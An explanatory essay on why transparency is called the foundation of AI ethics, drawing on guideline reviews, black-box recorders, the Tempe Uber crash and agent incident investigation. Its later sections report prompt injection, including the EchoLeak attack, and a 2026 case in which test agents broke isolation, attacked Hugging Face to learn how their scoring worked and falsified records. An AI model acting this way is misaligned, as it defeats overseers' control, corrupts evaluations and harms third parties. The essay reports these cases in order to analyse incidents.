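# Why transparency is treated as the foundation of AI ethics: investigating incidents, diagnosing bias and assigning responsibility

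## What does it mean to say that transparency comes first?

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build, use and govern artificial intelligence. The term now also covers the many codes, standards and recommendations that governments, companies, professional societies and international organisations have issued over the past ten years. Most of these documents are lists of principles, such as that AI systems should treat people fairly, do no harm and respect privacy, and that somebody should answer for what they do. Most of the lists also include transparency, which is roughly the demand that people should be able to find out what an AI system does and how. This demand is somewhat urgent because banks, courts, hospitals and carmakers use AI systems to make or guide decisions about people who have no way to see how those systems work.

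Many writers go further and give transparency a special place among the principles. They hold that it comes before the others, since nobody can tell whether a system is biased, find out why it injured someone or decide who is to blame without knowing how it behaved. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, which describes a draft engineering standard for autonomous systems, put this about as bluntly as anyone has: such systems do go wrong, people need transparency to discover how and why, and without enough of it accountability is impossible. (Accountability is a relation in which one party must answer to another, which can judge the answer and impose consequences.)

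Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "transparency" means. Computer scientists often call a process "transparent" when users never notice it running, which is nearly the opposite of what ethicists mean, as Turilli and Floridi (2009) pointed out in *The ethics of information transparency*. Ethicists use the word to mean visibility, but their definitions also vary. Winfield and colleagues found that the European Commission's expert group had split transparency into traceability, explainability and communication, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, treated it as a means of understanding and challenging a system's decisions.

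### One refused loan

The most useful definition treats transparency as a relation between a system, an audience and a purpose. A system is transparent to an audience for a given purpose when the audience has information about the system that they can understand and that is sufficient for that purpose. The same system may be transparent to one audience but not another, or for one purpose but not another, so we can't say whether a system is transparent without specifying both.

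On this definition, transparency differs from openness, which is a habit of disclosing things. Software is transparent to an audience when information about it exists, the audience can obtain and understand that information, and it is relevant to their question. A bank can therefore publish ten thousand pages about its software without helping its customers understand it, and a leak can make the same software transparent to journalists even if the bank tries to prevent the leak.

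Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score home loan applications and refuses a woman because of her score, though she has a good salary and has never missed a payment. She wants to know why, and she needs an answer that she can understand and that is specific enough to dispute or act on.

An auditor checking the bank for discrimination has little use for that answer, because a fair system and a grossly unfair one could both have produced the same refusal. The auditor needs thousands of decisions, along with each applicant's sex, age and ethnicity, and would also like to know which borrowers repaid.

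Suppose the refusal was a mistake. An update the night before had made the system read monthly incomes as annual ones, so everyone who applied that morning appeared to earn a twelfth of their actual income. Whoever investigates the mistake, like an accident investigator, needs a log of the figures the system received, the software version it was running, when its settings changed and what it produced. If the woman sues, the judge will want to know who installed the update, who was responsible for testing it and what the software vendor had promised the bank. A log of the system's behaviour doesn't contain that information. The judge will probably also need an expert to explain the investigator's findings.

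The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe, which covers loan recommendation systems by name, makes this idea measurable. It distinguishes five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Each audience has its own scale from 0 to 5, and each level above 0 is a requirement that an assessor finds either demonstrably present or absent. A system's scores can differ between audiences. A care robot with an excellent data recorder could score high for investigators but zero for the frail person it looks after, who needs to be able to ask it "why did you do that?" and get a plain reply. The model for investigators is the flight data recorder in an aircraft. Lawyers need to interpret what the investigators found, and may also want evidence about the manufacturer, such as whether it certified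 its quality management or assessed the robot's ethical risks beforehand. The draft has since become IEEE Standard 7001-2021, and *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* uses it to decide what a service robot should tell the people dealing with it.

### Record, explanation, attribution

The people around the refused loan want different kinds of knowledge, and much of the confusion about transparency comes from running these together.

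A *record* is timestamped evidence of what a system did, including its inputs, outputs, actions, versions and settings. The investigator wants a record, and the auditor wants many records to compare. The applicant asked for an *explanation*, which is an account of why the system produced a given output. A judge needs *attribution*, which is knowledge of which people or organisations made the choices that led to an outcome.

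Records, explanations and clear responsibility can each exist without the others. A bank that uses a large neural network can log every application and decision as easily as one that uses a simple formula, and still not know why the network rejected a particular applicant. If the bank finds that the system mistook her monthly income for her annual income, that explains the rejection but doesn't establish whether the bank or the vendor should have caught the mistake. And if the bank gives her an explanation without any record behind it, she can't check whether it is true.

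*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity, or lack of transparency, with credit scoring and loan qualification among its examples. A company or state may keep a system secret on purpose. People may lack the technical literacy to understand it. Or the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they work may make them hard to follow, even for an expert with full access.

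The distinction matters because the cures have little in common. Disclosure, or a court order, can end secrecy. Publishing the source code does nothing for an applicant who cannot read code; she needs an advocate who can. Neither step helps with sheer complexity, where the options are research into the model's internal workings or the choice of a simpler model in the first place. The damage differs as well. Secrecy can put record, explanation and attribution out of reach all at once, whereas complexity mostly hurts explanation. It leaves the log alone. Somebody who argues that AI is a black box and that therefore no one can investigate its failures has moved, without saying so, from a missing explanation to a missing record. (There is a duller way to end up with no record, which is that nobody kept one. No amount of candour or expertise repairs that afterwards.)

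### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the case for putting transparency first goes like this:

1. Each task of AI ethics (diagnosing bias, investigating an incident, protecting privacy and autonomy, assigning responsibility) requires somebody to know how the AI system behaved.
2. Nobody can know how a system behaved unless the system is transparent to them.
3. So transparency is a precondition of each of these tasks.
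4. What every task presupposes comes before all of them. So transparency comes first.

The argument looks hard to resist, partly because step 2 is close to true by definition. If transparency means that an audience has enough information for its purpose, then anyone who knows enough has transparency, however they got the information. An auditor who sends the bank's system ten thousand invented applications and tabulates the replies has made it transparent for her purpose without the bank's help. But people who write codes of ethics ask for more specific things, such as publishing the source code, explaining each decision, or telling people when an AI system is involved. If "transparency" means one of those, step 2 is a claim about the world that could be false.

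Three questions then need to be settled for each task. The first is which kind of knowledge the argument is about. "How the system behaved" can mean what it did or why it did it. Step 1 is most convincing when the phrase means a record of what the system did, since it is hard to imagine investigating an incident with no evidence of what happened. But the policies that people base on step 4 very often require an explanation of why the system did it. If the phrase changes meaning between steps, the later steps no longer follow from the earlier ones.

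The argument also leaves open who has to know. Step 1 requires only that "somebody" does. An investigator with confidential access could find the muddled incomes, in which case the argument supports access for investigators but not publication. To establish a right for the applicant, we must add the premise that the task cannot succeed unless she herself knows. That seems plausible for contesting a refusal, but much less so for measuring bias across a whole loan book.

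Calling transparency a "precondition" for fairness means that fairness is impossible without it. Most of the evidence people offer for this claim consists of cases where transparency helped, which is weaker support because people could sometimes have done the same task another way. People can just as easily mistake a necessary condition for a sufficient one, since a flawless explanation doesn't get a rejected applicant a loan if there is nowhere to appeal.

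The word "first" in step 4 is also ambiguous, since it can mean earlier or more important. A hospital needs electricity before it can do almost anything, but nobody ranks electricity above healing the sick. Likewise, transparency comes early in the order of work because it is a precondition, but this shows little about its importance. The difference matters when principles conflict. If the bank published all its loan records, the auditor's job would become easy, but every applicant's finances would become public. The bank can't decide what to do just from the fact that fairness and privacy both presuppose some transparency.

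### From enabling condition to fifth principle

The earlier philosophical version of the argument claims less than later ones. In 2009, Turilli and Floridi, a computer scientist and a philosopher of information, wrote about the information that companies release. They argued that transparency is a "pro-ethical condition", something that enables or impairs ethical principles, rather than an ethical principle itself. Their reason was that disclosure can be ethically neutral, as when an operating system notifies its user of new e-mail. Disclosure acquires moral weight only through its connections with ethical principles.

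They described two such connections. Accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent *depend* on information, because people cannot uphold them unless someone discloses it. Their examples were Ford's recall of 13 million Firestone tyres in 2001 and the recall of 10 million laptops whose batteries could catch fire, where public safety required warning people. Privacy, anonymity, freedom of expression and copyright *regulate* information by limiting who may see it, use it or pass it on. Transparency serves these principles less directly, by telling people what the limits are, as a consent form does.

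This already weakens the four-step argument, which lists privacy as one task among others. Step 3 fits the principles that depend on information well, but privacy largely works in the opposite direction, because it limits transparency about the data itself.

Turilli and Floridi gave as much weight to how disclosure can impair ethical principles as to how it can enable them. Information does harm when it is false, partial or excessive. Enron's accounts, which the audit firm Andersen had prepared from the company's financial data, were easy to understand but untrue. Turilli and Floridi therefore rejected both full disclosure and full secrecy as general policies and wanted organisations to weigh the consequences case by case.

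They also noticed a problem with treating transparency as the foundation. Published figures are worth little unless the reader can tell how someone collected, correlated and interpreted them. To hold a person accountable, one needs the data that went into a report, the report itself, and some way of knowing whether whoever produced it respected accuracy and fairness. Transparency therefore depends on accuracy and fairness, as well as the reverse. The definition in the draft standard has the same feature, since it counts only *honest* transfers of information. A defender of the argument can reply that honesty is part of what transparency means. That seems fair, but "transparency comes first" then partly means "honesty comes first", which is an older idea with no special connection to AI.

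Nine years later Floridi chaired AI4People, a committee of experts that set out to propose principles for AI in Europe. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, took six earlier statements of principle, which contained 47 principles between them, and compared them with the four classic principles of medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. The four covered most of the ground. What remained was a demand that all six statements made in different words, for "transparency", "accountability", "intelligibility" or systems that are "understandable and interpretable". The committee named it *explicability* and made it the fifth principle, one whose job is to enable the other four. (Philosophers still dispute whether it is a principle at all.)

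Floridi and colleagues divided explicability into intelligibility, meaning how an AI system works, and accountability, meaning who is responsible for the way it works. They argued that their other principles depend on it. For AI to do good and avoid harm, people must understand what good or harm it is doing to society. For AI to respect autonomy, people deciding whether to hand it a decision must know how it would act in their place. For AI to be just, the people and organisations behind it must answer for bad outcomes, which requires some understanding of why they happened.

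This spells out the first premise of the four-step argument and makes clear that the knowledge needed is different each time. Measuring good and harm requires evidence of effects, drawn from records of many cases. Deciding whether to delegate requires a prediction, which a bank manager could base on how the system had handled the last hundred thousand applications, without knowing anything about how it works. Only justice requires an explanation, and there the committee asked for "some understanding", along with attribution. It doesn't follow from these arguments that people must be able to understand the inner workings of every AI system.

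Defining explicability as both intelligibility and accountability also causes a problem. It makes "accountability requires explicability" partly true by definition, since accountability is already half of explicability. This makes it easy to miss that "accountability requires *intelligibility*" is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

### Counting the guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 AI ethics documents, most of them from after 2016, and identified eleven principles in them. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84, followed by justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

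Writers have long cited the figure of 73 out of 84 as proof of consensus; Winfield and colleagues, for instance, open their case for the standard with it. The figure needs careful reading, because Jobin and colleagues filed eight different terms under transparency, including explainability, interpretability, disclosure and communication. That breadth cannot fully explain the count, since the heading for justice was about twice as broad and still came second. But the documents agreed on very little about what should be disclosed, why or how. Some wanted companies to disclose source code, others how they use data, what the limitations of a system are, who is responsible for it or how much money they had invested. Most presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, others as a legal safeguard or a way to gain public trust, and a few connected it with democracy. Data protection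 offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical fixes.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and again found that transparency, which they grouped with explainability and auditability, was the most cited principle. They also reported two smaller reviews, by Hagendorff and by Fjeld and colleagues, in which transparency did not rank first.

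| Review | Documents | Share citing transparency | Its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | First |
| Hagendorff | 21 | 68% | Behind accountability, privacy and justice (77% each) |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | Behind fairness (100%), privacy and accountability (97% each) |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 89.5% of government documents | First overall |

Which principle ranks first therefore depends on which documents a reviewer picks, how the reviewer groups the terms, and who wrote the documents. In the sample of 200, governments cited transparency most, while private companies favoured reliability (87.5%) and civil society groups favoured fairness (88.2%). Geography makes less difference, at least among the countries that issue such documents. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) lists transparency as the most frequent principle in the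 United States, Canada, eight Asian jurisdictions and 13 European countries (one of the 13 is Amsterdam, a city). South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied less than 4.5% of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues found.

The documents are also not independent of one another. The 84 that Jobin and colleagues counted include the AI4People framework and all six statements that the AI4People committee merged to make it. Effy Vayena helped write both the framework and the Jobin paper. None of this is improper, but a synthesis of six documents adds less evidence than a seventh independent document would.

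According to Corrêa and colleagues, transparency was outside the ten most cited principles in 2014, when fairness, reliability and dignity led, and became the dominant one in 2018. Jobin and colleagues, citing the 2009 argument, suggested that it might rank high partly because the writers of a code need it for whatever else they care about. Corrêa and colleagues suggested a less flattering reason, that people may have preferred to worry about a problem they had some idea how to start on. Making machine learning models interpretable was already an established research area with its own techniques, while nobody knew where to begin with labour rights or truthfulness. The counts don't show which explanation is right, because a document that treats transparency as the basis of everything else adds as much to the tally as one that lists it ninth.

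### UNESCO's "often", and a stronger claim

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the most widely negotiated text in which governments take a position on which ethical principles come first. The UN agency's General Conference adopted it in November 2021, and states apply it voluntarily. Paragraph 37 describes transparency and explainability as "often essential preconditions" for respecting and protecting human rights, fundamental freedoms and ethical principles.

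The word "often" means that transparency is not always a precondition, so the sentence falls short of step 3. In the next sentence, UNESCO drops this qualification for one case and calls transparency *necessary* for national and international liability regimes to work effectively. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, so UNESCO's firmest claim concerns the judge's task in the loan example. UNESCO adds in the same paragraph that a lack of transparency could keep people from effectively challenging decisions based on an AI system's output, which might infringe their right to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

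Elsewhere UNESCO asked for all three kinds of knowledge, under different headings. Traceability, a demand for records, comes under responsibility and accountability. Explanation has its own paragraph, and the duty to explain is firmest for decisions whose effects on people are lasting, hard to reverse or otherwise risky. Attribution comes under human oversight, where member states are to ensure that responsibility can always be traced to a person or an existing legal entity. UNESCO also described transparency as information appropriate to "the respective addressees", and allowed that it may have to give way to privacy, safety or security. So UNESCO puts transparency before other principles in one paragraph and weighs it against them in the next. These positions are consistent only if "precondition" refers to some minimum of information and the weighing concerns anything above that.

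The boldest version of the argument came two years later from computer science. Earlier surveys had treated explainability as one of several pillars of responsible AI. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, compared nine of these surveys and proposed making explainability the foundation for six pillars: fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. They concluded that responsible AI could not exist without explainability. Their scheme puts explanation first and makes transparency depend on it, which is a definite and demanding answer to the question of which kind of knowledge is at stake.

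Part of Baker and Xiang's case depends on how they defined accountability. They counted a system as accountable if someone can explain its functions and decisions to users and authorities, which makes explainability a precondition by definition. If accountability means instead that a bank must answer for its refusals and pay when they were wrongful, one needs an argument to show that accountability requires explainability.

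The rest of the case is a review of studies in which explanation methods were useful. One example concerns an applicant who is refused a home loan. Developers can examine the decision with SHAP or LIME, two popular tools for post hoc explanation, which uses a second method to approximate the system after the fact. The accuracy of that approximation is disputed. If the tool shows that the applicant's gender contributed most to her refusal, the developers have found a bias they must correct. Another example is a 2021 study by Miron and colleagues of models that predict whether young offenders will commit further crimes. The researchers trained models on fixed traits such as sex and nationality, on changeable ones such as school performance, and on both together. LIME indicated that the models relied largely on the fixed traits wherever they were available. The researchers also compared error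 rates and found that the models were significantly more likely to mislabel men and foreigners as future reoffenders when those traits were included.

That last comparison needs only predictions, outcomes and the group each person belonged to, so the finding would have stood without LIME. The explanation added a clue about where the disparity came from, which is useful for repairing the model. The study is good evidence that explanations help with fairness, but it doesn't support the claim that fairness is impossible without them.

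## What does it take to find out why an AI system caused harm?

The case for putting transparency first looks strongest when something has gone wrong and somebody has to find out why. People who make it usually begin with aircraft. Larger planes have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders log more than a thousand quantities, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist who also worked on the draft IEEE standard, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist, argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry an equivalent recorder. They expected this "ethical black box" to be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establishing who was responsible.

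Winfield later went further in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, proposing that the law should require such a device in all robots and some AI systems, because without one it is "more or less impossible" to discover what a robot was doing, and why, just before an accident. The argument has some merit, since a loan-scoring program, unlike a crashed plane, leaves nothing for investigators to examine unless somebody designed it to keep a log. A recorder would obviously provide a record of what the robot was doing, but how much that record helps investigators explain why depends on what it contains and how complicated the machine is.

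### What the box holds

A robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and sends commands to its motors. The box keeps time-stamped data from all three stages: the sensor readings, the movements that the controller ordered and the ones that the motors actually made, and the controller's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so that recording cannot affect the robot's operation. (This leaves an awkward corner. Winfield and colleagues would like a robot to use its box to answer the question "Why did you just do that?", and they concede in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule.)

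Like other recorders, the box keeps the latest data and overwrites older data. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). This design suits sudden accidents but would be little help with a harm that builds up over months, such as a series of unfair refusals by a bank.

The 2022 paper includes a first draft of an open standard for the box, which anyone may read and implement for free. Each box must hold the robot's name, its manufacturer, and the name and contact details of a responsible person. The only compulsory operational data are the robot's clock time and a checksum, a number that helps to detect corrupted data. Everything else is optional, including battery level, camera images, and decisions with their reasons, presumably because robots carry such different equipment. A manufacturer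 could therefore comply without recording why its robot did anything. Winfield called the draft incomplete when he presented it in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), since it covers only the data and their format.

### Two accidents in one warehouse

To find out whether such a record is enough, someone has to give it to an investigator. Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, did this by staging accidents, which some volunteers acted out and others investigated without having seen the script. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan for the first, which involved an 85-year-old woman and the robot that helps her live at home. In July 2022, RoboTIPS staged a care-robot accident with five volunteers and a humanoid robot called Pepper.

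A later simulated accident, from February 2024, shows better how the evidence fits together. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), a volunteer called Paul (all the names are fictional) wears a powered suit that helps warehouse workers lift heavy boxes. Sensors on his upper arms measure his muscle activity, and the suit moves its elbow joints accordingly. In the script, Paul argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says that Paul shoved him using the suit's strength, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. He says the suit stopped responding, but the manager thinks he was too upset to control it.

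Two investigators inspected the scene, interviewed six people and then read the suit's log, which held twelve values for every second. They reached a conclusion about the falling box with high confidence. All the values in the log dropped to zero at the moment of the accident, which they took to mean that the suit had lost power, and this supported Paul's story over the manager's. They were right, as the project team had planned the power cut. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms at the time, which suggests that Paul did not push Mike, but a fault that day meant the log had no data from the muscle sensors. With only one reading a second, the log could also miss a shove.

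Even in the clear case, a row of zeros could mean that either the suit or the recorder had failed. Other evidence, including Paul's account that the suit would not move, made the zeros convincing as a sign that the suit had failed. The project team afterwards recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the machine is on and working. The two investigators, neither of them an expert on exoskeletons, also struggled to read the log and asked for software that would plot the data or play them back. A log doesn't make the suit transparent to people who can't interpret it.

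In retrospect, they thought they should have read the log before the interviews because they would have asked better questions, but they also worried that logs are persuasive and record only part of what happened.

One of the investigators' recommendations was a fail-safe to stop the suit from freezing under load when the power fails. That is good advice whatever cut the power, so they could give it without tracing the causes any further back. Another, based on the interviews, was that a senior manager's instruction to stop work should be binding. This was a single staged accident, investigated in a day, and the people who ran it had designed the recorder. Still, it is a fair demonstration that a missing record can leave a simple question unanswered.

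### When the machine is an AI agent

An AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions such as using a browser or running code, can do harm while every component works as its makers intended. That harm can be harder to explain than a suit losing power.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrowed a method from aviation and other dangerous industries, where investigators treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes, from an organisation's decisions to an operator's mistake. They sorted the causes of agent incidents into three kinds.

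*System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same between uses. They include the data and human feedback used to train it, the training method, the system prompt (instructions the developer supplies for every conversation) and the scaffolding (ordinary code that passes text between the model, its user and its tools). Even the developer can struggle to identify which of these factors caused a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter people excessively. The company's best explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused this together.

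*Contextual factors* are specific to the situation in which the harm occurred. The task may be vague or conflict with other instructions. A tool may be broken or give the agent more power than the task needs. Information may be missing, false or planted by an attacker.

*Cognitive errors* are flaws in the agent's behaviour. Ezell and colleagues imagined a coding assistant adding payments to a website. It might overlook code that already exists (a failure of observation), miss that subscribers must pay again each month (understanding), build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making) or leave out error handling (action execution). The labels describe observable behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues expressly did not assume that the agent thinks like a person. System and contextual factors bring about cognitive errors, which are the last step in the chain before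 the harm.

Investigators can use these categories to form hypotheses, but they then need evidence to test them. Ezell and colleagues divided this evidence into three groups. *Activity logs* record all the inputs and outputs of the model and of each piece of scaffolding, along with the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it acts). *System documentation and access* includes descriptions of how developers built and trained the system, change logs, the exact version and settings, and, in serious cases, access to the model itself so that investigators can rerun the incident. *Tool information* covers what each tool could do, what permissions it had and what state it was in.

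Ezell and colleagues use a running example of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. An agent browsing the web for its user sends the user's private information to a stranger. They name poor filtering of inputs as a possible system factor and the malicious page as a contextual one. Applying their other lists to this case gives more possible causes.

| Possible cause | Kind of factor | Record that tests it | What stays undecided without it |
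|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request was ambiguous | Contextual | The user's prompt | Whether the agent departed from its instructions at all |
| A web page contained hidden instructions | Contextual | The page as the agent received it | Whether anyone attacked the agent, since the page may have changed |
| The filter missed the malicious text | System | Scaffolding logs | Whether the filter failed, never ran, or gave a warning that had no effect |
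| A recent update weakened the defences | System | Change log | Whether the fault is new |
| The agent had more access than it needed | Contextual | Tool permissions | Whether tighter permissions would have prevented the leak |
| The agent took the attacker's text for the user's, or recognised it as foreign and complied anyway | Cognitive | Chain of thought | Which of the two happened |

The rows lead to different repairs. A developer can fix a filter, a company can block a website or narrow an agent's permissions, and confusion about whose instructions count may call for retraining. An investigator who has everything except the scaffolding logs will know that an attack occurred but not whether the filter needs fixing. The last row is the only one where the missing evidence is the system's reasoning. The chain of thought sometimes doesn't reflect what drove the model's output, and it helps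 only to the extent that it does.

Something close to this happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's e-mail. In 2025 researchers showed that a message with hidden instructions could make it reveal confidential data, a flaw they named EchoLeak. From the public notices, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had failed to stop either the malicious input or the harmful output, but not why. They also couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as foreign or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. Microsoft presumably knew enough to fix the flaw, but outsiders didn't know enough to judge whether the fix was adequate, so the lack of transparency here was mainly a matter of secrecy.

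Public databases of AI incidents also lack activity logs, since they draw on news articles and voluntary submissions. Companies often delete the logs, too. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues wanted developers to store complete logs for an initial period and to keep them longer where an agent handles money or other sensitive matters, though this would clearly reduce privacy. Their framework is still a proposal. They tried it on EchoLeak using only public information, so they have not shown that an investigator using it with full records would find causes that a less systematic investigator would miss.

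### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented example of an investigation that did have rich records is older. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car driving itself at about 40 miles an hour struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings 20 months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

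Uber gave the board the data the car had recorded and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the car's sensors had detected. The investigators used both to reconstruct how the system had classified the woman and where it had predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
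| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before. The table shows that the system kept changing its classification of her. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software to discard an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object, and then to predict its path afresh. The software treated an unknown object as stationary, and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. The woman was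 moving steadily across the road the whole time, but each reclassification discarded the record of her movement.

The car's response also followed from its design. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so in an emergency the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might have offered some protection, but the car was designed to switch them off whenever Uber's system was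 driving.

The investigators built this satisfying explanation from a log and a description of the software. None of the board's findings depends on why the classifier mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Answering that would require examining the inner workings of a learned model, which may be very hard, and Uber did not need the answer to make changes after the crash. It changed the software so that reclassified objects keep their tracking history, allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and made Volvo's systems available again.

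The logs were not enough to explain the crash, however. The board found that the "probable cause" was the operator's failure to watch the road. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before. The board then asked why Uber had relied so heavily on one person's attention. It found that the company had removed the second operator from its test cars, had rarely reviewed the recordings of its operators although it could have, and had given too little weight to people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The board attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

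Investigators can't learn about a company's safety culture from a sensor log. If the board had received only the data from the car, it could have recommended better software and a more attentive operator, but it would have missed the decision to have one operator instead of two. Tracing harm to such decisions is attribution, and the board needed it to address its recommendations to those who could act on them: Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and the association of state vehicle authorities.

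But the board does not assign fault or blame. Its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing parties, and federal law bars people from using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. It could name Uber's decisions as causes while leaving the courts to decide whether Uber should pay anyone.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 investigators faced a different problem because they had far more evidence than they could read. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. To investigate, OpenAI invited two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,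 who worked under contract to METR. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

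Their most interesting finding is that the agents, judging by the goals they stated in their chains of thought, attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how their tests were scored. Early reports had treated the break-in as theft. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before METR's findings, described the goal as stealing the solutions to the tests, and also reported a forensic analysis in which Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken in the way the task demands, and agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to trick the scoring software. They already knew how to produce the right answers, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would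 check how they had reached them. In fact, OpenAI was running no such check.

METR looked more closely at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other attempts. It judged the scorer to be the primary motive for around 60 and solutions or records for roughly 30. The figures are rough, since METR did not have time to check the classification in detail, and it thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The difference still matters for prevention, because a company that thinks its agents want the answers will guard them, but if it thinks the agents are trying to escape an impossible task, it also has reason to remove such tasks.

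A log of actions alone would have supported the first story about as well as the second. Here, unlike in Tempe, the investigators needed evidence of how the system had reasoned, and they had it because OpenAI had saved the chains of thought. In many of these, the agents also acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task, which makes it unlikely that they had simply misunderstood their instructions.

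METR disclosed that OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and that the two agreed on seven questions. These did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI allowed METR only thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, so it had to paraphrase the rest. METR also said that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again had influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that it stood by its conclusions.

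The data were incomplete and, at first, selective. On its first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, it received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and substantially expanded and revised its report. METR estimated that the final set covered a little over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board in the main week. Agents had also falsified parts of some records, and METR could not rule out that it had missed further cases.

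Most transcripts were also extremely long, often millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that a careful person would probably not have made. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Around 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR said it could not rule out that the AI analysts had lied to it, though it noticed no case of this. METR was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

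The opacity came from the number of transcripts rather than from complexity, the usual cause. A person could in principle have read any one of them and understood much of it, but there were too many for people to read them all, and the only readers fast enough were not entirely trustworthy.

Even perfect reading could not settle some questions. According to The Decoder, METR had said before its visits that a full investigation would require running all the models involved, reproducing the behaviour in similar situations and searching the training data for earlier cases. For the most thorough work, it also wanted experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes. METR could do little of this. After the incident, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that supplied about 95 per cent of the attackers, and even OpenAI's own researchers could not query it.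 METR could give a well-supported account of what the agents were after, but it did not establish why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would pursue it this way, which is what a developer most needs to know before training the next model.

### What companies must keep and report

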